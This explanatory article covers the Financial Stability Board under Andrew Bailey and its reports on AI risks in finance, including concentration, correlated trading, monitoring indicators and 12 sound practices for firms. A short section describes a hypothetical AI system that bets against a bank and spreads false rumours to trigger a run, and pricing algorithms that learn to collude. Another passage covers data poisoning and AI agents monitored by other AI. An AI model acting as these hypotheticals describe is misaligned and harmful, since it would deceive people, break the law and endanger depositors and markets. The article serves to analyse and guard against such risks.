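# Andrew Bailey as Chair of the Financial Stability Board and Its Work on AI in Finance

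## The Financial Stability Board, Bailey's appointment and the 2024 report on AI

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), based in Basel, Switzerland, is an international body that monitors risks to the global financial system and coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setting bodies. Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, has chaired it since 1 July 2025. The FSB focuses on financial stability, which is the ability of the financial system as a whole to keep working through shocks, while national supervisors oversee the soundness of individual banks and insurers. The FSB first studied artificial intelligence (AI) in finance in 2017 and returned to the subject in a November 2024 report, published before Bailey became chair.

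### Mandate and powers

The FSB replaced the Financial Stability Forum, a smaller group founded in 1999. After the 2008 financial crisis, the leaders of the G20, the group of major economies, wanted a body with more members and a stronger institutional basis. At their London summit in April 2009, they agreed to re-establish the Forum with a broader mandate. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Basel institution that hosts and funds the FSB, announced the decision in *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial Stability Board* (2009). The G20 leaders endorsed a charter in Pittsburgh in September 2009 and an amended one in 2012.

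The FSB's members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions and from the European Union. The other members are four international institutions, such as the International Monetary Fund, and six international committees and boards. Most of these six are standard-setting bodies, which write common standards for banks, insurers, securities markets and payment systems. All members sit in the Plenary, which makes every decision by consensus. According to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*, the Plenary has 73 representatives and the secretariat has 40 people, most of them on loan from member authorities.

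The Plenary's decisions are not binding. The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) ends with a provision that it "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". The FSB's articles of association (2025) are more explicit, providing that its activities and decisions "shall not be binding". A member can stay out of any activity that conflicts with its own legal or policy framework and can leave at any time.

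The FSB therefore has to work by persuasion. It publishes recommendations and regularly reports to the G20, often with a letter from the chair. Under the charter, members also make commitments that no court can enforce. They agree to implement international standards, undergo periodic peer reviews of one another, and take part in monitoring of agreed reforms. The FSB then reports on how far they have kept these commitments. Persuasion is easier because seats in the Plenary go to central bank governors, heads of regulatory agencies and deputy finance ministers, who often run the agencies that could turn a recommendation into a rule at home. Still, in October 2025 the FSB (2025) published interim findings from a review of the G20's financial reforms and concluded that members fell short of full, timely and consistent implementation, even though G20 leaders had explicitly backed the reforms.

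### Bailey's appointment and first letter

Bailey has been Governor of the Bank of England since March 2020. He became chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, in July 2016, after a series of posts at the Bank that included head of its banking supervisor (FSB, *Andrew Bailey*). A nomination committee unanimously recommended him as FSB chair in April 2025, when he was already chairing the FSB's committee on supervisory and regulatory cooperation (FSB, 2025). The Plenary confirmed him in Madrid on 11 June for a three-year term, to succeed Klaas Knot, then president of the Dutch central bank (FSB, 2025). The chair presides over the Plenary and speaks for the FSB in public, but acts on the Plenary's directions and cannot legally commit the FSB without its approval.

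Bailey set out three priorities in his first letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, which the FSB (2025) published in July. The first was better surveillance, so that authorities detect vulnerabilities earlier. The FSB uses "vulnerability" to mean a weakness in the financial system that could turn a shock into wider disruption. The second was to focus on key risks: investment funds and other lenders outside the banking system, the growth of private finance, and stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency. The third was to make the FSB more effective and pay closer attention to whether members carry out what they have agreed. The FSB (2025) added in its press release that it would publish its assessments of vulnerabilities.

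Bailey argued that countries need to coordinate because shocks cross borders, so no jurisdiction can secure financial stability alone. He also argued that when countries apply agreed standards unevenly, business can move to the places with the laxest rules and markets can fragment. Bailey warned the ministers that, given geopolitical tensions, they should not take for granted their ability to act together in a global shock. There was evidence of strain in the same letter, where he described an accompanying report on climate risk as an honest reflection of "different views on this subject among our members".

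Bailey did not mention AI in the letter. His closest reference was to "the emergence of new technologies", which he gave as one reason why surveillance had to change. Thirteen months later, in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) cautioned the same audience about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In the summer of 2025, though, AI was work that the FSB had resumed under Knot.

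### The November 2024 report and its evidence

The main product of that work was *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, which the FSB published on 14 November 2024 as an update of *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017). The 2017 report had already made much of the same argument. It warned that financial firms might come to depend on a few large technology companies, some of them outside the authority of financial regulators, that opaque models would be hard to audit, and that institutions with the same data and algorithms might react to a shock in the same way.

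By 2024, generative AI, which produces text, images or code from patterns in its training data, had emerged, along with the supply chain behind it. Dependence on outside technology companies had been a prospect in 2017 and now existed in specialised chips, cloud computing and ready-made models. The FSB also gave cyber risk its own section and added passages on AI-enabled fraud, disinformation and misaligned AI systems.

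The 2024 report had limited evidence on how much AI financial firms were using. Conversations with firms and authorities strongly suggested that adoption had risen since 2017, but survey figures varied widely. In surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the share of respondents using machine learning rose from 67% in 2019 to 72% in 2022. Answering was voluntary, and 63% of the firms approached in the first survey and 58% in the second did not reply. The sample also over-represented large firms, and the FSB cautioned against treating it as representative of British finance. In a US Census Bureau survey from June 2024, only 4.7% of firms across the economy used any of five AI technologies to produce goods and services. The figure for finance was higher but below 6.7%.

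Part of this gap probably comes from differences between the questions. A bank that uses AI only in its back office might well answer no to the American question. The FSB suggested that another reason is competition, which pushes firms to be seen trying AI, so their marketing may overstate how much they use it.

National authorities were not much better informed. They tended to collect data irregularly and from narrow groups of institutions, and they knew even less about lightly regulated firms. The most serious gap was in knowing how important AI was to firms' work. Lenders, insurers and asset managers already used it in credit decisions, claims processing and portfolio management, but the FSB could not establish whether it was central to those tasks or merely helped with them. The FSB's account of the risks therefore largely describes what could happen if firms came to rely on AI heavily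 enough.

### How trouble at one firm could spread

The FSB singled out four vulnerabilities that could increase systemic risk, the risk of disruption across the whole financial system. The first it listed was third-party dependencies and service provider concentration. A third-party dependency is a financial firm's reliance on an outside company for a service. For example, a bank might screen payments for fraud with an AI model rented from a vendor, which runs the model on a cloud company's computers. The cloud company, in turn, buys its chips from one of very few suppliers. If the cloud company has an outage, the bank loses its screening and must either delay payments or let them through unchecked.

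Concentration, the reliance of many firms on the same few providers, spreads this problem beyond one bank, because every bank that depends on that cloud company loses the service at the same time. Two banks with different AI vendors may share the exposure without realising it, since specialised vendors often run on the same clouds. Switching is also slow and costly for a firm that has designed its systems around a particular model.

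According to the FSB, the damage from an AI service failing depends on how widely firms use AI and on the service's criticality and substitutability. Criticality is how badly a failure would harm a firm's viability, key operations or ability to meet its legal duties, and substitutability is how easily and quickly the firm could replace the service. An outage in payment screening or liquidity management could stop a bank from functioning normally, while losing a tool that summarises documents would be a nuisance. The FSB also worried about software engineers across the industry relying on the same few code-writing tools to maintain payment and core banking systems.

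In 2024 the FSB found that concentration in the AI supply chain was greatest in chips and least in model training, where several companies had competitive products. High training costs and the ties between large technology companies and AI laboratories could increase concentration, while good open models, which anyone can download, could reduce it. The FSB conceded that some concentration is hard to avoid in businesses where scale brings large advantages, and that working closely with one provider can sometimes make a firm more resilient.

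Market correlations can do harm without any outage. If many investment firms use models that learned from similar data, the models will tend to make similar predictions and recommend selling the same assets at the same time when bad news arrives. With many sellers and few buyers, prices fall further than the news alone would justify, which can prompt more selling. Even if each firm acts sensibly, their combined selling makes the market more volatile and less liquid, and raises the chance of a flash crash, a sudden and very steep drop in prices. Similar risks exist in lending and insurance. For example, if many lenders assess borrowers with the same model, they may all stop lending to the same people at once.

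The FSB gave several reasons why firms might end up with similar models. Firms copy one another. A model may improve as more people use it, attracting more users, and few models may be good enough to use. Providers also often keep their training data secret, so firms can share a data source without knowing it. Automation would speed up the whole sequence. Some companies already have semi-automated treasury services, which could move deposits out of a bank within moments of bad news. If many trading firms used the "kill switches" on their automated systems at the same time, their sudden withdrawal could worsen the stress.

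This mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The FSB cited no market episode caused by similar AI models, and in 2017 it had quoted an earlier finding of no empirical evidence that the algorithms or portfolios of automated investment advisers were converging. AI could also have the opposite effect if it allows firms to build more individual strategies. The FSB expected little effect on correlations as long as firms used language models mainly for internal work such as drafting documents and finding information. It also pointed to existing defences, including the circuit breakers that exchanges use to halt trading when prices move too fast.

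On cyber risk, the FSB said that generative AI helps attackers write malicious software, impersonate people and compose convincing messages, and lowers the skill they need. Each AI system that a bank installs also gives them new ways to attack. They can corrupt the data from which a model learns, or feed it inputs that make it disclose confidential information. An attack on one ordinary firm may affect only that firm, but an attack on a payment system, a central bank or a provider that many firms cannot easily replace is a matter of financial stability, because the service stops for everyone who uses it. The damage can then spread if depositors and lenders lose confidence and withdraw money from institutions that they fear may be next.

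AI also helps defenders, and most of the central bank security experts in one survey expected generative AI to bring more benefits than risks to cybersecurity. The FSB worried that attackers might benefit first, because banks adopt new tools cautiously and under rules that criminals ignore. That concern became far more prominent in Bailey's 2026 warnings.

The remaining vulnerability combines model risk, data quality and governance. Model risk is the risk of loss or bad decisions because a model is wrong, misused or poorly understood. A bank can usually check a conventional credit model by comparing its predictions with what borrowers did. A large language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, produces free text, which is harder to score and may contain false statements worded as if they were certain. The bank often cannot inspect the training data either. Governance, the internal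 checks on who may use a model and for what, can fall behind when tools are so easy to obtain.

These problems arise inside a firm, and the FSB explained how they could spread to the wider system less fully than it did for the other vulnerabilities. The systemic risk seems to come from timing and shared models. Large errors may be more likely during extreme volatility, and they take longer to diagnose and correct when the model is opaque. If many firms have built on the same pre-trained model, they could all act on the same error during a crisis. In 2017, the FSB gave a reason to expect such errors, noting that many models were being trained on data from a period of low volatility and might give poor advice in a severe downturn.

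### Fraud, disinformation and misaligned AI systems

The FSB discussed three further dangers more briefly. Fraudsters can use synthetic voices and video to pass a bank's security checks or deceive its customers, and can fabricate evidence for false insurance claims. The FSB thought that criminals might have the advantage here too in the short run, because fake content was easier to generate than to detect.

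Disinformation could set off a bank run or a flash crash. The FSB had a small real example from May 2023, when a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, probably made by an AI image generator, appeared to move share prices briefly. Whoever made it may not have been targeting financial markets.

The FSB defines misaligned AI systems as those that either fail to do what was intended or fail to meet legal and regulatory requirements. Read literally, this covers even a system that does exactly what its owner wants but breaks the law in doing so. Such systems pursue the objective they are given, and their designers may fail to write every legal and ethical limit into it. The FSB took a hypothetical example from a speech by the American bank regulator Michael Hsu, in which a system told to maximise profit bets against a bank's shares and then spreads false rumours to start a run on the bank.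 It also cited research closer to current practice, in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high through collusive strategies without communicating with one another. That research makes unintended coordination credible, but it falls far short of showing that a system could provoke a bank run by itself.

### Existing rules and three requests to authorities

The FSB judged that existing frameworks already address many of these vulnerabilities, because regulated firms must manage their outside suppliers, models and cyber defences whether or not AI is involved. It did not propose new rules for AI, but it thought that more work might be needed to make these frameworks comprehensive. It also noted that some authorities had adopted or were considering guidance specific to AI.

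The report closed with three requests to national authorities, standard-setting bodies and the FSB itself. The FSB has to word such requests carefully. It wrote in the report that these bodies "may wish to" consider the proposals, but used the firmer phrase "calls on" in the accompanying press release (FSB, 2024).

The FSB first asked authorities to close the data gaps through surveys, regulatory reporting, public disclosures and more contact with AI developers. It took this up itself in its October 2025 report on monitoring. It also asked authorities to check whether their rules are sufficient, at home and internationally, and whether differences between sectors favour some firms over others, such as new entrants over established banks. Guidance for financial firms came later, with the sound practices of 2026.

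The third request was to build supervisory capacity by sharing information and good practice across borders and using AI tools in supervision. In a 2023 survey that the FSB cited, 59% of authorities already used some form of supervisory technology. But most of the 64 financial regulators in a survey of such technology reported shortages in data science and essential computing skills, which they would need to judge the models that banks were using.

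## The October 2025 report on monitoring AI in finance

South Africa, which held the G20 presidency in 2025, asked the FSB how financial authorities could monitor the spread of AI and related vulnerabilities. In response, the FSB published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* on 10 October 2025. It was the FSB's first AI report under Bailey, and it followed up on the 2024 request for better data.

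Much of the new evidence came from a survey of FSB members in early 2025, before Bailey took over. The FSB received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. Most respondents were supervisors describing their own work. The FSB also interviewed authorities with experience of monitoring AI, reviewed published data, and met financial firms, academics and AI providers.

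### What authorities collect

A large majority of the respondents to the FSB collect data on AI adoption, most often by surveying firms, which can usually decline to take part. Fewer than half of the respondents collect this data every year, and none collects it more often.

The results are hard to compare across countries. Some authorities use the definition of AI in the EU's AI Act or the one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), others have their own, and a few have none. Firms also differ in how they classify a model they bought and then modified. One bank may report it as a third-party model and another as an internal one, so a country's figure for dependence on third parties partly reflects how its banks label their models.

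Authorities know less about vulnerabilities than about adoption. Many ask firms whether they use third-party AI, but only a few ask how critical it is. Few collect information on market correlations, and the FSB saw little evidence that authorities were examining in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service.

The FSB did not publish figures on staff or skills, so the survey is only indirect evidence of supervisory capacity. Still, the pattern is fairly clear. Authorities can count what firms tell them, but have trouble with questions that require examining a firm's systems or combining data from many firms. Respondents mentioned the cost of collecting data and the follow-up conversations needed to make sense of it. They also found it difficult to monitor AI companies outside their legal remit. Infrequent surveys are a particular problem with AI because it changes quickly. The FSB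 noted that cheaper open models, new providers and models that work through problems in several steps had arrived in the eleven months between its two reports.

### Indicators for each vulnerability

The FSB gave authorities a list of possible indicators to choose from. Direct indicators measure AI use or a vulnerability itself, while proxy indicators provide only indirect evidence of it. The FSB itself applied these labels to adoption and market correlations. The other entries below are examples from its list, classified here using its definitions.

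| Subject | Direct indicator | Proxy indicator |
|---|---|---|
| AI adoption | Inventory of firms' AI uses, by activity and importance | AI patent applications; AI-related jobs |
| Third-party dependencies and concentration | Number of critical AI services that depend on one provider | Cost and performance of rival services, as a sign of how easily firms could switch |
| Market correlations | None available | Number of firms using the same pre-trained model; how far AI trades without human involvement |
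| Cyber risk | Number of AI-related attacks on financial firms | Register of AI tools that firms use for defence |
| Model risk, data quality and governance | Number of supervisory findings about poor management of AI models | Share of AI models among all the models a firm uses |
| Fraud and disinformation | Number of fraud cases involving fake audio, video or identities | Customer complaints |
| Misaligned AI systems | None specific | Reviews of firms' model inventories and risk management |

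Proxies are cheap because the data already exist, but they can mislead. The largest American banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years. AI's share of their patents grew for most of that time and then levelled off for three years. Yet lenders' use of AI rose sharply in 2025, according to the US Census Bureau's business survey. An authority that watched only patents might have concluded that banks were losing interest. Patents are also a poor measure of dependence on outside companies, because a bank that rents a model from a vendor has no reason to file one. The FSB advised authorities to read several proxies together.

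Counting incidents gives more direct evidence, as long as authorities count the same things. The FSB suggested using the standard format it had published in April 2025 for reporting cyber and operational incidents.

The FSB could not name a specific indicator for misaligned AI systems because the problem is new and complex and methods for finding such systems are poorly developed. It still suggested looking at the share of critical systems that do not operate within legal, regulatory and ethical limits. To report that share, firms would have to identify their misaligned systems, which neither they nor the authorities can do reliably. For example, a system that occasionally breaks a rule may look like one making ordinary errors.

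### Why market correlations are hardest to measure

To find out whether AI makes investors act alike, an authority must learn which firms use which models, and for what decisions. It must then separate the models' effect from other reasons prices move together, such as investors reading the same news. The FSB said that direct measures, such as stress tests or data on how AI models interact, were not available, and that there was still little evidence that AI-driven correlations affected markets.

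The FSB cited a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, as an example of a promising method. They studied American share trading during ChatGPT outages. An outage removes the tool from all its users at once, for reasons probably unrelated to the stock market, so if trading changes during the outage, the missing tool is a likely cause.

According to Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, the researchers studied eight major ChatGPT outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, which lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell, especially in the shares of companies that had just released news. The size of the fall is uncertain. Chong puts it at roughly 10% of average volume, while Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, a later article from the same university, puts it at about 6%.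 Volume fell markedly only after about 30 minutes of an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information and not to place orders.

The study shows that some investors depended on ChatGPT, but it does not show that ChatGPT led them to trade in the same direction. The researchers could not see what investors asked it or how they used the answers. In the published version, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) also found a long-run benefit of AI-assisted trading, which made share prices more informative.

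More direct evidence came after the FSB's report. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examined 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024, focusing on retail investors (individuals who trade for themselves). For each of 2,340 stocks, it compared trading during an outage with trading at the same time of day over the previous five trading days. The strongest common movement across the market explained about 17% of the variation in five-minute returns when ChatGPT was working and about 11% during outages. Market-wide volatility was also lower during outages. The paper concluded that ChatGPT brings retail investors' beliefs closer together and leads them to overreact collectively when they sell.

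The FSB had feared this kind of effect, but the study covered one chatbot and stocks popular with retail investors, and it had no data on individual accounts or conversations. The results provide little evidence of how professional investors' models would behave in a crisis.

Cheng told Lee that large institutions use several AI tools, so the loss of one should not shut down the market. But if nearly everyone followed the same tool, there would be only "one voice in the market". Having several providers therefore protects investors from an outage, but protects them less from correlated trading if the rival models give similar advice.

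*AIDA* (2026) has since improved the data on outages by compiling a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI providers and comparing it with blockchain trading records. During outages, the creation of new trading code stalled, but programs already running kept trading. In that market at least, AI seems to matter more for writing trading software than for operating it.

### The generative AI supply chain

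Authorities have made the most progress in monitoring third-party dependencies, and the FSB used generative AI as a case study. Few financial firms can afford to build a leading model, so many must either use an outside model or go without generative AI.

The FSB divided the supply chain into five layers:

- Chips do the calculations needed to train and run models. This was still the most concentrated layer in 2025, with Nvidia among its main companies.
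- Cloud computing companies rent out the machines on which most advanced models run. A few global companies dominate, and customers find it costly to switch.
- Training data are the text, images and other material from which models learn. Companies with many users collect more data, which help them improve their services and attract still more users.
- Pre-trained models are general-purpose systems that developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek train and then offer to others. High development costs favour large companies.
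- Applications are the products that people use, such as a chatbot for bank staff. Concentration varies with the type of product.

A bank may have a contract only for the application and not know who supplies the other layers.

Vertical integration, in which one company controls several layers, makes these dependencies harder to escape. For example, a company may sell cloud computing together with its own models and chips. The package can be cheaper, faster and easier to install, but a bank that wants a different model may also have to move its data and software to another cloud. The FSB therefore suggested that authorities count the services that depend on "closely connected" providers, as well as those that depend on a single provider.

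Open-weight models could reduce this dependence. Their developers publish the learned parameters, so a bank can download a model and run it on its own computers, even during an outage at the developer. The FSB cited DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a capable, lower-cost open-weight model. In July 2025, six of the 25 highest-ranked models on LMArena, a public leaderboard, had open-source licences, but closed models were still more widely used.

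A bank that downloads a model still needs chips and skilled staff. It may also have no contract with the developer, and so little recourse if the model has a serious flaw. If many banks download the same model, they avoid a shared outage but may still share its errors. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, noted that open-weight models and AI agents had become more sophisticated. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee thought these advances were deepening interconnections through common technologies and providers, and Bailey raised the same concern with the G20.

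### Survey figures from Britain, Switzerland and Japan

The newest British figures come from the fourth survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October 2026. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they rated highly material, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the reported relationships with such providers. Of the responding firms, 86% used AI, up from 75% in the Bank of England's 2024 survey.

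The FSB had to rely on the 2024 survey. In that survey, third parties supplied 33% of AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. Firms rated about 16% of those third-party uses as highly material. The three most often named model providers received 44% of all mentions, up from 18% in 2022.

Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that firms rated about 7% of their AI systems as highly material in 2026, down from 16% in 2024. The number of highly material systems rose, but their share fell because firms reported many more systems of lesser importance. These percentages imply that roughly 10% of third-party systems were highly material in 2026, compared with about 5% of the rest. In 2024 both shares were around 16%. Outside suppliers therefore seem to have become more prominent in firms' most important work.

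Only 24% of responding firms reported deep knowledge of third-party AI, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves. 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts.

The changes between surveys are uncertain because participation was voluntary and, as the regulators warned, differences in respondents and scope limit direct comparisons. But the 2026 figures don't suggest that dependence has eased since the FSB's report.

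Other countries had less detailed figures. Switzerland's financial regulator found that most firms used external AI providers and that many smaller institutions relied on them entirely. More than 90% of the Swiss respondents that used AI in 2024 had generative chatbots from AI companies. Japan's Financial Services Agency found in 2024 that many firms bought AI from vendors and some used open-source models to avoid relying on one supplier.

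### Four tests for dependence on a provider

The FSB drew on its 2023 guidance to judge whether dependence on an AI provider threatens the financial system. It considered criticality, concentration, substitutability and systemic relevance. Systemic relevance depends on the other three and on how quickly the provider can restore the service.

Suppose a country has ten banks of equal size, and seven use the same developer's model to screen payments for fraud. One day the model stops working.

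Each bank has a simpler backup system that flags 20,000 payments a day for staff to check, but staff can check only 12,000. Each bank's backlog then grows by 8,000 a day. That makes the service critical, although the backup gives the banks some time.

Concentration is high, since seven of the ten banks have lost the same service. The other three cannot easily take over all of those banks' payments. They may also be affected if the fault is at a cloud company that their own vendors use too.

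How serious the failure becomes depends on substitutability. If the banks can install another model in two days, each has a backlog of 16,000 payments, which its staff can clear over the following days. Some payments arrive late and customers complain, but the financial system probably copes. If replacement takes three months, the backlog would in theory reach 720,000 payments at each bank and about five million across the seven. To prevent that, the banks would have to block large numbers of payments or release them unchecked, and either could damage confidence in the payment system. Replacement might also take longer than planned, because all seven banks would be asking the same few vendors for help at once.

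The dependence is therefore systemically relevant in the three-month case and probably not in the two-day case, although the developer's market share is 70% in both. An authority that only counts providers cannot tell the two cases apart. It needs a realistic estimate of how long replacing the developer would take, but authorities have examined substitutability least.

### Technology-neutral rules and the gaps in the data

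In interviews with the FSB, authorities said they preferred technology-neutral rules, which apply the same way whatever technology a firm uses. They planned to rely on existing frameworks unless AI-specific ones became necessary. This approach is reasonable because a bank that loses its fraud screening faces much the same problem whether the software was a language model or a list of fixed rules. A rule tied to the current definition of AI could also soon be out of date.

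To decide whether AI-specific rules have become necessary, authorities need to know how much critical work firms have given to AI, how quickly firms could replace it, and whether using it makes firms act alike. They admit they measure these things poorly. General incident reports provide limited help because authorities struggle to identify which events involve AI.

An authority could collect data on AI without writing AI-specific rules, for example by adding a question about AI to its existing incident forms and supplier registers. The FSB recommended building on existing reporting in this way, partly to keep costs down.

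It is harder to keep the burden low and still collect good data. One authority attributed its very high response rate to simple questions, but a supervisor cannot learn from a simple question how long a bank would need to replace a model. In the 2026 British survey, only 105 of the 196 responding firms completed the full version. But ten firms accounted for 43% of the AI systems reported, so a supervisor could learn a lot by questioning the heaviest users closely and asking the others little more than which providers they use. The short questions would still matter, because many small firms may depend on the same vendor.

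The Bank of England, which Bailey leads, has been criticized for its own approach. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published a report on whether British regulators were doing enough about AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the committee's description of a "wait and see" approach, writing in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the Bank was acting proactively.

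### Work on indicators since the report

When it published the report, the FSB (2025) announced that it would help members align their definitions and indicators. The report said only that the FSB and standard-setting bodies "could" work towards this where feasible. The *FSB Work Programme for 2026* (2026) scheduled one publication on AI, which covers sound practices for financial firms, and included no separate project on indicators or definitions. Members may have continued the work in private, but the FSB's public work moved from measuring AI to advising the firms that use it.

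Britain has done more. The Bank of England made AI adoption a core supervisory priority, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). In May 2025, the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority also set up the AI Consortium, a forum with industry. The consortium planned a 2026 report on dependence on a few model providers and the risk of AI-driven market contagion.

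Britain also has legal powers over some of the suppliers. The Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, and regulators were due to begin overseeing their services to the financial sector on 13 July 2026, Wraight reported. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but the list includes no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

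## The 12 sound practices for financial firms

The FSB wrote its 2024 and 2025 reports on AI mainly for financial authorities. In 2026 it made 12 recommendations to banks, insurers, asset managers and other financial companies on how to adopt AI. It called them sound practices and strongly encouraged boards and senior managers to refer to them. Many of the safeguards in the earlier reports depend on firms, such as a backup for a bank's fraud model, which a supervisor can ask about but the bank has to build.

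### From the June draft to the October report

The FSB opened the consultation on 10 June 2026 with its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) and took comments until 22 July. It published the final report on 15 October, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). G20 finance ministers and central bank governors were due to meet in Bangkok the same day.

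The practices came from Bailey's former committee on supervisory and regulatory cooperation. Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chaired it by then, and Ho Hern Shin of the Monetary Authority of Singapore led its AI workstream. Bailey's public role was to introduce the finished practices in his October letter to the G20.

The United States, which held the G20 presidency in 2026, had asked for the practices, along with reports on subjects such as modernising regulation (Basar, 2026, *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*). Bowman, an American official, chaired the committee that carried out the request. In a speech on 7 July, while the consultation was open, she said that she was working with regulators around the world to emphasise innovation, including AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). She also called on regulators to scale back oversight requirements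 for smaller institutions (Randall, 2026, *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*).

Parts of the draft fit those views. The FSB wrote that not adopting AI may also be risky for a firm, for example if it becomes worse at detecting fraud. It advised smaller and simpler firms to apply only the relevant practices or modify them. But this does not prove that Washington shaped the text. Regulators have long scaled their demands to a firm's size, and the FSB gave the risks of AI about as many pages as its uses and benefits.

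### The practices in three groups

The draft has three groups of practices. Practices 1 to 4 cover the governance of the whole firm, practices 5 to 10 cover the management of each AI use from design to retirement, and practices 11 and 12 cover cyber risk and outside suppliers. The final report kept all 12.

| Practice | Recommendation to firms |
|---|---|
| **Governance** | |
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | Fit AI adoption to the firm's strategy and the risk it is willing to take |
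| 2. Governance and accountability | Set out who is responsible for what |
| 3. AI risk management | Add AI to existing risk management and record where the firm uses it |
| 4. Organisational adaptability | Update skills and controls as AI changes |
| **AI lifecycle** | |
| 5. Risk assessment | Rate each use by importance and risk, before launch and afterwards |
| 6. Selection | Choose a model that suits the task and its risks |
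| 7. Data governance | Keep data accurate, complete, reliable and secure |
| 8. Explainability and transparency | Use more understandable models where feasible, or add other controls |
| 9. Performance management | Test systems and keep monitoring them |
| 10. Human oversight | Match supervision to the risk and autonomy of each use |
| **Cyber and third-party risk** | |
| 11. Cyber and ICT security | Include AI in security tests and share information on threats |
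| 12. Third-party risk management | Manage dependence on suppliers and plan for disruption |

Most of the governance advice extends what large firms already do. The board decides how much risk the firm will accept and may prohibit some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical business areas. The unit that wants an AI tool assesses it, a separate risk team checks the assessment, and auditors review both. The FSB was concerned about "shadow AI", tools that employees use without permission, because a firm cannot manage tools it does not know about. Some firms in its case studies restrict staff to specified tools on approved platforms.

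The FSB took its case studies from real firms, which it did not name. The examples make the advice concrete but are weaker as evidence that AI works. In one, a large regional bank used machine learning to warn of trouble among small-business borrowers. In 2022, it identified over 95% of bad loans at least three months before the borrowers had difficulty repaying. But the FSB gave no figure for false alarms, and a model that flagged every borrower would have caught 100%. More than 80% of the borrowers the bank flagged avoided default, but some might have recovered without its help. A firm that followed practice 9 would want to know the number of false alarms and how many borrowers would have recovered anyway before it relied on such a model.

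### Risk assessment

The FSB recommended that firms assess each AI use for risk and for materiality, meaning how much it matters to the business. How strictly a firm applies most of the other practices depends on its risk assessment.

A bank might want one AI tool to summarise internal meetings and another to decide on small-business loans. It might rate the meeting tool as low risk, record it in its inventory, forbid staff to enter customer data and check a few summaries each month. With a faulty loan model, the bank could reject sound borrowers, incur losses and break lending laws. It would therefore test the model on past applications, have the risk team challenge the results and tell senior managers before launch. The bank would also reassess a tool when its use changes. For example, if loan officers started using the meeting tool to draft credit recommendations, its low risk rating would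 no longer be right.

The weakness is that each firm rates its own AI systems, and a low rating saves it money. Firms in the 2026 British survey rated few of their AI systems as highly material. Those ratings may well be accurate, since many AI tools do minor office work, but most systems would then qualify for lighter controls. A supervisor checking the practices could start by asking how a firm arrived at its low ratings.

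### Explainability

Explainability is how well people can understand why a model produced a particular result. The FSB noted that without it, firms find it harder to detect bias, confirm that they are obeying the law and distinguish causes from coincidences.

In the lending example, the bank might compare a decision tree with a neural network. A small decision tree applies a series of tests, so a loan officer can trace a refusal to, say, falling sales and two missed payments. A neural network combines many inputs in ways that are much harder to trace, but it may predict defaults better. If the two are almost equally accurate, the bank has a good reason to choose the tree. If the network is much better, the bank could use it and add what the FSB calls compensating controls. It might have staff review refusals, limit the size of loans the model can approve, and check whether similar applicants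 get different answers.

The FSB recommended the more explainable option only "if appropriate and feasible". For generative AI it often isn't feasible, because no simple model can draft a credit report or answer a customer's question as well. Firms then have to rely mostly on compensating controls, and the main one is usually human oversight.

### Human oversight and AI agents

The FSB warned that having a person involved does not guarantee effective oversight. Staff may assume that a system is nearly always right, and they may develop automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without thinking critically about it.

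One of the FSB's success stories shows the difficulty of relying on people to catch AI errors. A medium-sized bank built an assistant that uses generative AI to extract figures from documents and draft credit proposals for small businesses. Preparing a preliminary proposal used to take more than a day and now takes 15 minutes. In tests, the assistant matched manual reviewers at spotting inconsistent data and signs of fraud. But its accuracy in extracting financial data was described only as over 80%, so almost one item in five could be wrong. The credit approver is supposed to catch those errors, but rechecking every figure would use up much of the time saved, and some errors will get through if approvers don't.

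Agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement, is even harder to oversee because an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake in any of them. The FSB considered it impractical for people to monitor agents' decisions in real time as their use grows, and suggested that monitoring may sometimes require another AI system. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* treated this suggestion as a central feature of the draft. Using AI as a monitor is a reasonable response to the volume of decisions, but a monitor built on the same model as the agent might miss the agent's errors.

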